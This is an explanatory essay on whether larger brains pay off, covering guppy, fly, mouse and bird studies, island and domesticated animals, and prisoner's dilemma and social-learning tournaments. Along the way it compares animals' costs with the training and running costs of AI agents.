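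The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe objected that small-brained females might have eaten less during training and so had less chance to connect the symbols with food. They also suggested that large-brained females might be hungrier and so more motivated. Kotrschal and colleagues replied that the fish received no other food and all ate every day. In a separate test of 24 females, they found no significant difference in willingness to eat a new food. A test that small could have missed a moderate difference, but a later one with 120 fish also found no effect of brain size on how much they ate.

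The males may have lacked the right incentive. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), in *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning*, put 36 males through a maze once a day for two weeks, with a female at the end. Large-brained and small-brained males took about equally long on the first day, but over the last three days the large-brained males reached the female in 47 seconds on average and the small-brained males in 86. The groups did not differ in how soon they left the starting area, which suggests that they were about equally motivated.

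The large-brained fish had smaller guts than the small-brained ones, by 8% in females and 20% in males, and they had fewer young. Aiello and Wheeler had predicted the trade-off between brain and gut size, but Navarrete and colleagues had not found it across mammals.

In *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2015) found no sign that large-brained guppies made up for their smaller guts by eating more or digesting food better, although the study had only twelve measurements of digestion because guppies produce so little waste. The researchers also measured young guppies weekly for ten weeks. Large-brained females grew more slowly than small-brained ones, especially early on, and were significantly smaller at six weeks. Males grew at the same rate regardless of brain size, and by the age of two years the groups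 no longer differed in length. The result for females supports Kuzawa's explanation of slow growth in children, because the researchers had changed brain size themselves.

### Survival among predators

To find out whether a larger brain helps a guppy survive, Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015), in *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, built six artificial streams and put 800 guppies in each. Half were from the large-brained lines and half from the small-brained ones, with equal numbers of males and females. After the fish had settled in, the team added a pike cichlid, a natural predator of guppies, to each stream. Thirteen weeks later, these shares of the fish were still alive:

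| | Small-brained | Large-brained |
|---|---|---|
| Females | 43.6% | 50.2% |
| Males | 40.0% | 38.3% |

Large-brained females were about 15% more likely to survive than small-brained females. The difference among males was small enough to be due to chance.

Colour may explain why the males did not benefit. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2015), in *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies*, found that large-brained males had longer tails and brighter markings, including 31.8% more iridescent colour. Females prefer colourful males, but predators can also see them more easily. The team did not test this explanation in the streams. The longer tails and brighter markings also count against a simple energy budget in which every other trait that takes a lot of energy shrinks when the brain grows.

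The researchers fed the fish in the streams nearly as much as they could eat, so the experiment measured how much a larger brain helps against predators, but not how much it hinders the fish when food is scarce. The researchers also did not weigh the females' better survival against their having fewer young, so it is still unclear which guppies would leave more descendants in the wild.

### Flies that learn better but compete worse

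The flies that Mery and Kawecki bred for learning survived less well as larvae when food was scarce, before they were old enough to use that ability. The researchers put a fixed number of fly eggs in each vial with eggs from a white-eyed strain and so little food that fewer than half of the larvae could survive. Kawecki reports that flies from ordinary lines made up about 80% of the survivors in their vials, while flies from the learning lines made up only about 55% in theirs.

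Inbreeding can also weaken laboratory animals, and selection makes it more likely because fewer individuals become parents. The researchers tested for this by crossing separate lines selected for learning, which should have restored the larvae's ability to compete if inbreeding had reduced it. They concluded that inbreeding was not the cause, and that the genes that improved learning probably also made the larvae worse competitors.

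Burger, Kolss and colleagues (2008) found in *Learning Ability and Longevity* that the lives of flies bred for learning were also 15% shorter on average than those of flies from unselected lines. Flies bred for long life learned almost 40% less well when young. Flies bred to survive on very poor food also became worse learners. Kawecki considers the larvae's handicap more important than the shorter lifespan, because wild flies rarely live long enough to age.

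The larvae's handicap comes from having the ability to learn, whether or not the fly ever uses it. In *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, Mery and Kawecki (2004) tested for a separate handicap from using it by comparing genetically similar flies, some of which repeatedly had to learn while others did not.

Better learning does not always bring a large disadvantage. *What are the costs of learning* describes parasitoid wasps, which lay their eggs in other insects, that researchers had bred to learn quickly. These wasps lived as long as ordinary wasps and were just as fertile. When the researchers stopped selecting for fast learning, the ability gradually declined, which suggests that it had a small disadvantage that did not show up in the other measurements. The wasps also lived in comfortable conditions. The learning flies developed normally in such conditions too,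 and their larvae fell behind only when food was scarce.

*Nematode mind* points out that two traits can be negatively correlated for reasons other than limited resources, so even a clear trade-off need not be about energy. For example, a gene that helps neurons form memories might do unrelated harm elsewhere in the body.

### Mice that learn better without larger brains

After the first guppy results, Aiello told National Geographic that she was wary of applying them to other animals and would like to see similar work in mammals such as mice (*Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*). A later mouse experiment selected for energy use instead of brain size.

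In *Brain size, gut size and cognitive abilities*, Goncerzewicz, Górkiewicz and colleagues (2022) studied mice from two lines, one bred for high basal metabolic rate and the other for low. After adjusting for body mass, the lines' metabolic rates differed by about 50%. The high-metabolism mice had larger guts, livers, hearts and kidneys, but their brains were not significantly larger.

The mice lived in groups in cages that automatically recorded their behaviour. When sugar was added to one of two water bottles, the high-metabolism mice learned to choose it faster than the others. When a bottle contained bitter quinine, they learned to avoid it, while the other mice hardly changed their behaviour. The high-metabolism mice did not visit the corners of the cage more often or drink more of the sweet water, so neither restlessness nor a stronger taste for sugar explains the result. The connections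 between neurons in their hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, also strengthened more after stimulation.

In 2025, Goncerzewicz and colleagues looked for a physical explanation for the difference in learning. The hippocampus was the same size in all the lines, but in the high-metabolism mice its cells contained more of an enzyme that helps produce energy, and one region had more of the tiny spines through which neurons connect. Their neurons were packed more densely than those of ordinary mice, but not significantly more densely than those of the low-metabolism mice, so the number of neurons alone is unlikely to explain the difference in learning.

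These results rest on one high-metabolism line and one low-metabolism line, compared with four ordinary ones. Genes can become more or less common in a small population by chance, and with only one line in each direction, it is hard to distinguish this from selection. Several of the 2025 differences were borderline statistically significant. The researchers calculated that some of the larger differences, including the one in spines, were too big for chance to explain, but a second pair of lines would be better evidence.

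The mice ate more and had larger guts, rather than saving energy elsewhere in the body as the expensive tissue hypothesis would suggest. The expensive brain hypothesis allows for either response, but animals can eat more only if more food is available, and the laboratory supplied it.

The mice also show why brain size is an imperfect measure of cognition. Their brains improved in ways that weighing them would not reveal, although the improvements had drawbacks. A larger brain also does not improve every kind of learning. The guppies bred for large brains showed no difference in strategy when researchers repeatedly switched which choice brought a reward, according to *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test*. In humans, brain size explains only a modest part of the variation in intelligence, as van Schaik and colleagues note.

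### How the costs of AI differ

Every guppy has to grow its own brain, and its parents' brains do not make this any cheaper. A developer trains an AI model once, and all its copies share the cost. If training costs *F*, the model completes *N* tasks in its lifetime and each task costs *r* to run, the average cost per task is

*F*/*N* + *r*.

In the earlier example, the strong agent cost $1.00 a task to run and the cheap one cost $0.10. If the strong agent's model also cost $90 million more to train, the extra training would add $0.90 a task over 100 million tasks, as much as the difference in running costs. Over 10 billion tasks it would add less than a cent a task, but the strong agent would still cost $0.90 more to run each time. The cost of a large brain is therefore more like that of a model with few users than that of a popular one. A model that is obsolete within months may never run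 enough tasks to make its training cheap per task.

Running an AI agent is more like feeding a brain, because each copy needs computing power for each task. But an agent uses most of its computing power when it has work to do, and its owner can switch it off. A server that keeps a model ready still ties up hardware and uses some electricity. When computing power is short, the owner can run fewer copies or send easy tasks to a cheaper model, whereas a starving animal has to keep feeding its brain.

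A copy also needs no childhood, because it has all of the model's abilities as soon as it starts, although a company may still have to connect it to databases and write its instructions. The developer faces the bootstrapping problem instead, because it must pay for training before the model earns anything. Investors can fund the training, as parents provide for young mammals. Without investors, a developer may be unable to train a large model even if customers would eventually pay for it.

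The conflict between a large brain and many offspring has a close parallel in AI agents. On a fixed computing budget, the strong agent handles only a tenth as many tasks as the cheap one, but it can make up for this if it earns enough to buy more computing power, just as a cleverer animal may find more food. The flies' weaker larvae have no obvious counterpart, since that handicap probably came from genes with more than one effect. Experiments on models would be needed to find out whether training a model to be more capable makes it worse at something else.

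Size is an unreliable guide to capability in AI too. A developer can improve a model without adding weights by training it on better data, which raises the cost of development but not necessarily of each task. The owner can also let a model generate more tokens before it answers, much as the mice's brains used more energy without growing.

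## Where do small-brained animals do as well or better?

The cognitive buffer hypothesis predicts that species in harsh, changeable places will have large brains, because a large brain helps an animal learn, remember and try new behaviour when conditions worsen. The woodpecker finch of the Galápagos, for example, usually picks insects off leaves, but when drought drives the insects into crevices, it gets them out with tools. However, an animal has to feed its brain even in a famine, so one might instead expect species in such places to have small brains.

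If the hypothesis is right, species in variable climates should have large brains for their body size, and large-brained species should do well in places new to them. Biologists have found support for both predictions, but they have also found whole groups of animals that don't fit.

### Large brains in changing and unfamiliar places

Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016), in *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, measured the brain sizes of 1,217 bird species by filling museum skulls with lead shot. They used 15 years of satellite images to estimate how much plant growth varied within and between years across each species' range. Among birds that stay in one region all year, those in more variable regions had larger brains for their body size. Differences in diet, habitat, social life and speed of development did not explain the pattern. Brain size mostly follows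 body size, though, and environmental variation accounted for only about 4% of the differences between species. It explained much more within some groups, including 44% among owls.

Mammals released outside their native ranges provide a different kind of test. Sol, Bacher and colleagues (2008), in *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments*, found that 343 of 446 releases led to a lasting population. Species with larger brains for their body size succeeded more often, while absolute brain size made no difference. Relative brain size still predicted success after the researchers accounted for the number of animals released and the range of habitats each species uses, but the number released was the stronger predictor.

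Birds and most amphibians and reptiles show the same pattern. *Smart Moves* reports that larger-brained amphibians and reptiles established themselves more often in six of seven world regions. In Australasia the smaller-brained species did better, perhaps because food there is too scarce to support a large brain. Fish are a clearer exception. John Drake compared 39 introduced species and found that parental investment and number of young mattered but brain size did not, according to Practical Fishkeeping's *Brain size not important for invasive species*. *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot Success* also found no effect of brain size among parrots in the United States. Only the time since a species first arrived predicted whether it was breeding there, although the model left out basic information such as how many birds had escaped.

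These results are all correlations, so they leave the order of events uncertain. Birds may have evolved larger brains after moving into variable climates, or birds that already had large brains may have been the ones that could move in. Carlos Botero, who studied the question with Trevor Fristoe and Andrew Iwaniuk in 2017, told Birding Wire that their evidence favoured the second explanation. If so, large brains first evolved for some other reason and later helped these birds spread into variable climates.

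Brain size also has many possible causes, and no single one explains much. *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds* (Hardie and Cooney, 2022) tested diet, feeding technique, migration, social life and early development in 1,886 species. Each explained about 1% or less of the variation in relative brain size. Different factors mattered in different groups of birds, and in three of the thirteen groups analyzed separately, none of them mattered. A pattern that holds for birds on average may therefore not hold for a particular group, such as ducks or hawks.

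### Two ways to survive a northern winter

Grouse live all year in some of the coldest and least predictable places on Earth, yet they have some of the smallest brains of any birds for their body size. Sayol and colleagues had noticed that the order that includes grouse, pheasants and turkeys did not follow the general pattern. Fristoe and Botero (2019), in *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*, investigated whether such birds were a statistical accident or had a different way of coping with winter.

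They used data on 2,062 species to estimate the expected brain size at each body size. Their main test covered 1,280 non-migratory species, and they analysed 623 migratory species separately. They left out seabirds because temperatures on land are a poor guide to conditions at sea. They then used more than a century of monthly temperature and rainfall records to divide the world's land into six climate regions, ranging from warm and stable to cold, seasonal and unpredictable.

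Cold regions have few resident species, so an unusual mix of brain sizes could arise there by chance. To check this, Fristoe and Botero compared each region with random draws from the worldwide list. For a region with 60 species, they would pick 60 species at random, record the spread of brain sizes and repeat this 10,000 times. If hardly any draws contained as many small-brained species as the real region, chance would be a poor explanation.

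In most of the world, the distribution of brain sizes had a single peak, with many species near the middle and few at the extremes. In the harshest regions, it had two peaks. Large-brained and small-brained residents were both more common than in the random draws, and species with medium-sized brains were almost absent.

Large-brained residents such as ravens and owls were the more common type. Some northern birds with large brains store food in autumn and find it again in winter, search for food in groups or switch between ways of feeding. The small-brained residents combined three other traits:

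- **A coarse but reliable diet.** Buds, twigs and conifer needles are available all winter, even in deep snow. They are also fibrous, and digesting them takes a large gut that itself uses a lot of energy.
- **Many young.** A population that loses many adults in a bad winter can recover quickly if the survivors lay many eggs.
- **A large body.** Large animals lose heat more slowly and can store more fat. They also have room for the gut that a fibrous diet requires.

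Large-brained birds are more limited in these traits than small-brained ones. Across the world, leaves and twigs make up anywhere from almost none to almost all of a small-brained species' diet, but large-brained species never rely on them heavily. Some small-brained species breed quickly and others slowly, whereas large-brained species do not lay many eggs. In the tropics, many small-brained birds have nutritious diets and breed slowly. Small-brained birds seem to need the whole combination of traits only in the cold, where those with small bodies or few young are nearly absent. The evidence on breeding comes from only 272 species, and the limit on diet fell just short of statistical significance when Fristoe and Botero calculated relative brain size in a simpler way.

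They suggest that medium-sized brains fail because they are too small to solve the problems of winter but still use energy that the bird needs for a large gut or many eggs. Suppose that, for every 100 adults, these numbers die and join the breeding population in a typical year:

| | Small brain | Medium brain | Large brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults that die | 50 | 55 | 15 |
| Young that start breeding | 60 | 40 | 20 |
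| Change in population | +10 | −15 | +5 |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the number of young falls steadily as brains get larger, but deaths fall sharply only once the brain is large enough to get a bird through the winter. Populations with small or large brains can persist, while the one in between dies out. Fristoe and Botero did not measure deaths in this way, but *Big-brained birds survive better in nature*, which compared over 300 populations of 220 bird species, supports the idea that adults with large brains live longer.

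Migrants breed in the same cold regions but leave before winter, and the distribution of their brain sizes has a single peak. This suggests that winter causes the split among residents. Fristoe and Botero think that mild summers matter too, because birds that live on stored food need a season to collect it. Where cold and scarcity are permanent, the small-brained strategy might be the only one that works.

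The random draws treat every species as a separate case, which is a weakness. Grouse are close relatives that probably inherited their small brains and tough stomachs from the same ancestors, so a dozen successful species may be a single evolutionary success. Fristoe and Botero think that small brains, large guts and large clutches existed in warmer places first and happened to suit the cold. Their data show that small-brained birds can live alongside large-brained ones in a difficult environment, but not that the environment caused any species to evolve a smaller brain.

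### Islands where brains shrank, and islands where they grew

Fossils can show whether a lineage's brain shrank. The ancestors of *Myotragus balearicus*, a goat-like animal about 50 cm tall at the shoulder, spent more than five million years on the Balearic Islands with no mammalian predators and no competing plant-eaters, according to *Body Shape and Life Style of the Extinct Balearic Dormouse Hypnomys*. Their bodies and brains shrank during that time.

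How much smaller the brain of *Myotragus* was depends on which ancestor it is compared with. *Virtual endocast of the Late Miocene Hoplitomeryx matthei* (Orgebin, van der Geer and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that it was about 17% smaller than the brains of related mainland animals from around the time its ancestors reached the islands. Even some of that difference may have been inherited from a small-brained ancestor.

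Orgebin and colleagues scanned the skull of *Hoplitomeryx*, a five-horned animal that lived on an island in what is now southern Italy. Its encephalization quotient (brain size divided by the size expected for its body) was 0.68, compared with 0.44 for *Myotragus* and 0.63 for a living wild sheep. *Hoplitomeryx* shared its island with crocodiles, a giant eagle and several related species that competed with it, which may be why its brain shrank little or not at all. Two islands are too few to show that predators made the difference.

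*Myotragus* survived for millions of years with its small brain. *Molecular dating of caprines using ancient DNA sequences of Myotragus balearicus* reports that it disappeared from Mallorca between 3700 and 2040 BC, probably after the first people arrived. An animal can do without an ability as long as its environment doesn't require it, but may not be able to regain the ability in time once it is needed.

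Island life does not always produce small brains. *Increased brain size of the dwarf Channel Island fox* (Schoenberger, Wang and Edmands, 2025) measured 287 skulls from foxes on six islands off California and from their larger mainland relatives. On five of the islands, the foxes had larger brains for their body size than mainland foxes. The exception was San Nicolas, which has the fewest resources of the six and no trees to climb for fruit and birds. Foxes also have to hunt, whereas *Myotragus* ate plants.

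A larger relative brain size need not mean a larger brain, however. The encephalization quotient that Schoenberger and colleagues used is

brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3)).

If a fox's body shrinks by 40% and its brain by 20%, its quotient rises by about 12%. A higher quotient may therefore mean only that the body shrank faster than the brain.

Island birds provide better evidence of growth in brain size. *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands* (Sayol, Downing and colleagues, 2018) compared 110 island species with 1,821 mainland ones. The island birds had larger brains for their body size, even when each was compared with its closest mainland relative, and smaller bodies did not explain the difference. In reconstructions of ancestral brain size, lineages that reached islands had not started with larger brains than those that stayed on the mainland,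 so the growth probably came after they arrived.

The best-fitting explanation for island birds' larger brains was that plant growth varies more from year to year on islands, and birds there cannot easily move elsewhere in a bad year. Island birds also develop more slowly, which gives their brains more time to grow. *How to behave when marooned*, a review of behaviour on islands, lists an exception among birds, an extinct New Zealand eagle whose brain was small for its body, possibly because its body had grown faster than its brain.

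### Bats, barnacles and cattle

Brains can also shrink in animals that face plenty of competition. Kamran Safi, Marc Seid and Dina Dechmann (2005), in *Bigger is not always better*, estimated the brain sizes of ancestral bats from those of living species. Bats that evolved to fly fast have smaller brains than their ancestors did, while agile bats that hunt in cluttered places such as forests have larger ones. Open air contains fewer obstacles, so a fast-flying bat may gain little from the extra brain tissue it would have to carry and feed.

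Animals that stop moving need even less brain. Oysters and mussels descend from molluscs with heads, but they have no head and only a few small clusters of nerve cells. A young sea squirt swims until it finds a surface to settle on, then breaks down much of the nervous system it used for swimming. The adult grows a new nervous system for filtering food from the water, although popular accounts often say that it eats its own brain and lives without one.

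Some parasites have gone further and lost most or all of their nervous system. The barnacle *Sacculina* starts life as a swimming larva with limbs. Inside a crab, it grows into a network of roots that absorb food, with no limbs, no gut and very little nervous system. The crab finds the food, avoids predators and tends the parasite's eggs as if they were its own. Myxozoans, relatives of jellyfish that live inside fish and worms, have no nervous system at all.

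Domesticated mammals also tend to have smaller brains than their wild ancestors. This is so common that Schoenberger and colleagues treated the island foxes' large brains as evidence that people had never domesticated them, even though people probably carried the foxes' ancestors to some of the islands. The usual explanation is that animals have less to work out when people feed and shelter them.

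Cattle fit this explanation. *Intensive human contact correlates with smaller brains* (Balcarcel, Veitschegger and colleagues, 2021) found that domestic cattle had brains about a quarter smaller than those of the aurochs, their wild ancestor. Dairy cattle, which people handle constantly, had smaller brains than cattle bred for bullfighting. But farmers also choose calm animals for breeding, so brains may have shrunk as a side effect of selection for docility. Despite their smaller brains, cattle now number more than a billion, while the last known aurochs died in Poland in 1627.

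### Did human brains shrink too?

People rely on one another for food, protection and knowledge, so some researchers have looked for a similar change in humans. DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021), in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, analysed 985 skulls from human ancestors and modern people to find when the trend in brain size changed. They concluded that brains began to shrink about 3,000 years ago. They suggested that people in large societies could store knowledge in writing and share decisions, so each person needed less brain tissue. They compared these societies to ant colonies, which divide tasks among many small-brained workers.

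In *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction in brain size?* (2022), Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data. They pointed out that more than half the skulls came from the last 100 years, while the rest were spread over almost ten million years. With so few skulls from around 3,000 years ago, the method could not reliably date a change to that time. They found no shrinkage over the last 30,000 years, and probably none over the last 300,000.

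DeSilva and colleagues replied in 2023 that human brains had shrunk, but treated the date and the cause as open questions. The date matters for their explanation because writing cannot have caused a change that began before writing existed. Brain size is only loosely linked to intelligence in humans, so a slightly smaller brain would not prove that people had become less intelligent.

### Large brains and the risk of extinction

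Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016) compared 474 species in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*. They used path analysis, which estimates how much of a link between two traits runs through other traits. Mammals with large brains for their body size had longer pregnancies, weaned their young later and had smaller litters, and these traits were linked to a higher risk of extinction. Across the whole sample, the researchers found no direct benefit of a large brain that offset this risk, even when they considered different types of threat separately.

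The invented birds in the earlier table show how this can happen. Suppose hunters start killing an extra 10 of every 100 adults each year. The small-brained population stops growing but holds steady. The large-brained birds still survive the winter far better, but their population goes from growing by 5% a year to shrinking by 5%, and halves in about 14 years.

This result is consistent with the success of large-brained mammals in new places, where an introduced animal mostly has to find unfamiliar food and avoid unfamiliar predators. Learning helps with both, but it helps much less against guns or the clearing of a forest. The extinction study is also correlational and measured risk under modern human pressure. The same species had survived with large brains and slow breeding for a very long time before that.

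### When less cognition is enough

In these cases, small-brained animals do well under four conditions, some of which have closer counterparts in AI than others.

Grouse eat conifer needles, a reliable, low-grade food that takes little intelligence to find. Much office work is similar, such as copying figures from invoices or sorting messages by subject. Each task is worth little, there is always more of it, and a cleverer agent would not earn a higher fee. Just as grouse put energy into a large gut, an owner could put the savings from a cheap agent into better connections to the company's databases. The gap between small-brained and large-brained species may not carry over to agents, though, because a bird has to feed its gut and its brain from one energy budget, while a company can use both cheap and clever agents.

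Small-brained animals tend to need less time and energy to reproduce. The comparison with AI agents is weakest here, because copies of a capable agent need computing power but no time to grow up. A closer parallel is the time needed to replace a whole model. If a security flaw made two models unusable, the developer of the smaller one could probably train a successor sooner.

**Threats that thinking cannot avert.** An agent's skill at processing invoices does not protect it from a power cut, its supplier's bankruptcy or a law against using it. An owner might survive these better with several cheap agents from different suppliers than with one excellent agent. Unlike an animal, an AI agent does not have to foresee such threats, because its owner can plan for them. Some threats with no close parallel among animals could also fall mainly on the most capable systems, for example if a regulator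 restricted only those.

**Some animals rely on a host or keeper to do the thinking.** *Sacculina* depends on the crab's brain, and a dairy cow depends on the farmer's. An AI agent also needs little ability if a person or a more capable agent gives it one small, clearly defined step at a time. This is also a close parallel, but the person or the more capable agent still has to do the thinking. A company could run a hundred simple agents under one capable agent that plans their work. The simple agents would be far more numerous, but they couldn't do the job without the capable one.

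## Do sophisticated strategies beat simple ones in contests?

Ravens and grouse differ in many ways besides their brains, so it is hard to isolate the effect of intelligence. Contests between computer programs are easier to interpret because researchers set the rules, can read each program's code, and can repeat a contest thousands of times.

### Why Tit for Tat won

Many of these contests use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the cooperator gets nothing. A player gets more points by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get fewer if they both defect than if they both cooperate. When the same players meet repeatedly, a player can punish a defection in later rounds.

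The political scientist Robert Axelrod recruited mainly game theorists to write programs for a tournament of the repeated game, and published the results in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). Each of the 14 entries played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. Tit for Tat, the simplest entry, scored the most points. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Axelrod then held a second tournament, whose entrants received a detailed analysis of the first. Tit for Tat won again in a field of 63 programs, including the random one.

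Tit for Tat cannot outscore its opponent in a match, because it defects only after the opponent has. As Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) point out in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Tit for Tat won none of its matches in the first tournament, and the program that won the most matches came eleventh. Tit for Tat came first because Axelrod ranked programs by total points. It averaged 504 points a match, compared with 600 for 200 rounds of mutual cooperation.

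Rapoport and colleagues used the scores from that tournament to see how a different format would have changed the result. They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, sent each group's winner to a final, and repeated this for all 756,756 possible divisions. Tit for Tat won 11% of these tournaments, while a program by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi won 30%.

Tideman and Chieruzzi's program beat Tit for Tat by only 5 points, 600 to 595, and only because it knew when the match would end. The two programs cooperated for 198 rounds, which gave them 594 points each. In round 199 Tideman and Chieruzzi's program defected and got 5 points while Tit for Tat got 0, and in round 200 both programs defected and got 1 point each. In the second tournament, Axelrod prevented this by not telling entrants how long the matches would be.

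*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) recovered the original programs and reran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won 63% of the runs, and a more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen won 31%. Borufsen's program usually played like Tit for Tat, but it could break out of a cycle of retaliation. Every 25 rounds it also checked whether its opponent seemed to be playing at random or mostly defecting, and if so it started to defect.

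The second tournament suited Tit for Tat. Many entrants knew it had won before and wrote programs that would cooperate with it, so players cooperated 75% of the time. The tournament also had no accidental moves, which hurt Tit for Tat. If one of two cooperating copies defects by mistake, the other retaliates in the next round, the first retaliates in the round after that, and they keep taking turns defecting, which lowers their average from 3 points a round to 2.5. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1% of moves at random, Tit for Tat fell below Borufsen's program, which came only tenth.

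They also entered the original programs in a field of 272 strategies. Most of the top places went to strategies that researchers had trained by automated search instead of writing by hand. These cooperated with one another and exploited weaker players. Borufsen's program was the highest of the originals, in sixteenth place. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) had already shown that strategies trained against more than 170 opponents could win standard tournaments. But *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) tested 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found that no strategy does well everywhere.

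None of these tournaments deducted points for complexity. In the field of 272, the winner averaged 2.802 points a round and Borufsen's program averaged 2.735. Deducting 0.07 points a round from the winner for extra computation would have erased its lead.

### Extortion

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson described strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that can extort points from an opponent. An extortion strategy cooperates with a probability that depends only on what happened in the last round. The probabilities are chosen to guarantee that, over a long match, the extortioner gains a fixed multiple, χ, of what its opponent gains. Gains here are points above the 1 per round that both players would get if they always defected.

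The opponent can increase its own score only by increasing the extortioner's even more. Its best response is to cooperate every time. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, give the resulting scores per round:

extortioner: (2 + 13χ) / (2 + 3χ)

opponent: (12 + 3χ) / (2 + 3χ)

If χ is 3, the extortioner gets 3.73 points and the opponent 1.91. But when two extortioners meet, they end up defecting and get 1 point each. Suppose some extortioners enter a population whose members always cooperate. While extortioners are rare, they mostly meet cooperators and earn more than the cooperators do. Once they make up more than 44% of the population, they meet each other so often that the cooperators earn more.

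Adami and Hintze also tested a related strategy that holds its opponent's average at 2 points, whatever the opponent does. They matched it against Pavlov, a simple strategy that repeats its last move if it got 3 or 5 points and otherwise switches. These are the average scores per round of the strategy on the left:

| | Against the coercive strategy | Against Pavlov |
|---|---|---|
| Coercive strategy | 2.00 | 2.45 |
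| Pavlov | 2.00 | 3.00 |

The coercive strategy beats Pavlov in every match, by 2.45 points to 2. But in a population with equal numbers of each, it averages 2.23 points and Pavlov averages 2.50, because Pavlov scores well against itself. Pavlov also averages more in any other mixture, and it took over the population in Adami and Hintze's simulations of 1,024 players.

Extortioners can succeed in very small populations, according to *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013). In a population of two, for example, an extortioner never meets another extortioner and needs to outscore only one rival. In larger populations, selection replaces extortioners with generous strategies, which let an opponent score higher to keep cooperation going.

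A coercive strategy could avoid this problem if it recognised its own kind and cooperated with them. Adami and Hintze calculated that such a strategy would drive out players who always defect if it started with more than 20% of the population, but they expected the advantage to be short-lived because rivals could evolve to counter the recognition. *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2018) found that some strategies trained for evolving populations developed a "handshake", a pattern of moves by which copies recognise each other, which made them better at resisting invaders. Strategies with long memories also did well among the 164 compared, so sophistication can help in an evolving population as long as a strategy cooperates with its own copies.

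### Why copying beat working things out

Rendell and colleagues (2010), in *Why Copy Others?*, offered a prize of €10,000 for the best strategy for learning in a changing environment. Their simulation had 100 possible behaviours, most with a low payoff and a few with a high one, and the payoffs changed from time to time. In each round, an individual could do one of three things:

- **Innovate:** learn a new behaviour at random and find out exactly what it pays.
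- **Observe:** copy a behaviour that someone else is using, with some risk of error.
- **Exploit:** use a behaviour it already knows and collect the payoff.

Each individual had a 1 in 50 chance of dying each round. Individuals with higher average payoffs were more likely to produce the replacements, which inherited their parent's strategy. The researchers received 104 entries, tested them in pairs, and then put the best ten into a single population.

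The winner, *discountmachine*, and the runner-up learned almost entirely by copying, although most theory had predicted that the best strategies would mix copying with innovating. Their success was surprising because copying took a round, just as innovating did, and 53% of attempts to copy in the first stage taught the copier nothing new.

Copying worked because individuals usually used the best behaviour they knew. If the average behaviour yields 10 points, an individual that innovates can expect 10. Under the kind of payoff distribution Rendell and colleagues used, the best of three random behaviours yields about 18 on average, and the best of five about 23. An individual that copies another who knows three behaviours can therefore expect about 18 points after one round of learning. When the researchers changed the simulation so that copiers could not benefit this way, copying did poorly.

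Copying depends on someone trying the three behaviours first. The strategies that did best in the tournament tended to have the lowest average payoffs when everyone in a population used the same strategy. In a population of pure copiers, new behaviours could enter only through copying mistakes, and without them payoffs could not stay high. In a mixed population, copying strategies still came first and second because they could copy what others had discovered.

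*Discountmachine* was also more sophisticated than its reliance on copying suggests. If it had learned *i* rounds ago that a behaviour paid *w*, it estimated the current payoff as

*w*(1 − *p*)^*i* + *m*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*i*),

where *p* is the estimated chance that a payoff changes in any round and *m* is the average payoff of all behaviours. Suppose a behaviour paid 40 points ten rounds ago, the average is 10 and payoffs have a 5% chance of changing each round. The estimate is then about 28 points. This helped *discountmachine* decide when its information was too old to rely on.

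*The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (Miu, Rendell and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up tournament with 51 entries that added a fourth choice of spending a round improving a known behaviour. The improver earned nothing during that round, but anyone could later copy the improved version. While behaviours were still crude, strategies that chose carefully when to improve them did best. Once behaviours were highly refined, a strategy that copied once and then never learned again could invade the population. The winning entry improved behaviours at first and stopped when it estimated that others had already made most of the improvements.

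Like the copiers, developers who distil a cheap model from a more capable one avoid much of the work of discovery, but they need someone else to keep training more capable models.

### When shorter is faster

Copiers save time by using other individuals' discoveries. Molecules and programs can go further and lose parts of themselves that their environment makes unnecessary.

In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule* (Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman, 1967), the researchers put RNA from a virus into a test tube with the enzyme that copies it and the raw materials for new copies. After 20 minutes they moved a small sample to a fresh tube, where the copying continued. They did this 74 times and gradually cut the interval to five minutes, so that only the RNA that was copied fastest was likely to be carried into the next tube.

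The virus's RNA normally carries instructions for making its protein coat and part of the copying enzyme. Neither was any use in a test tube where the researchers supplied the enzyme. After the fourth transfer, the RNA could no longer produce infectious viruses. By the 74th, it had lost 83% of its length. The enzyme now produced RNA 2.6 times as fast and, because each molecule was shorter, made new molecules about 15 times as fast.

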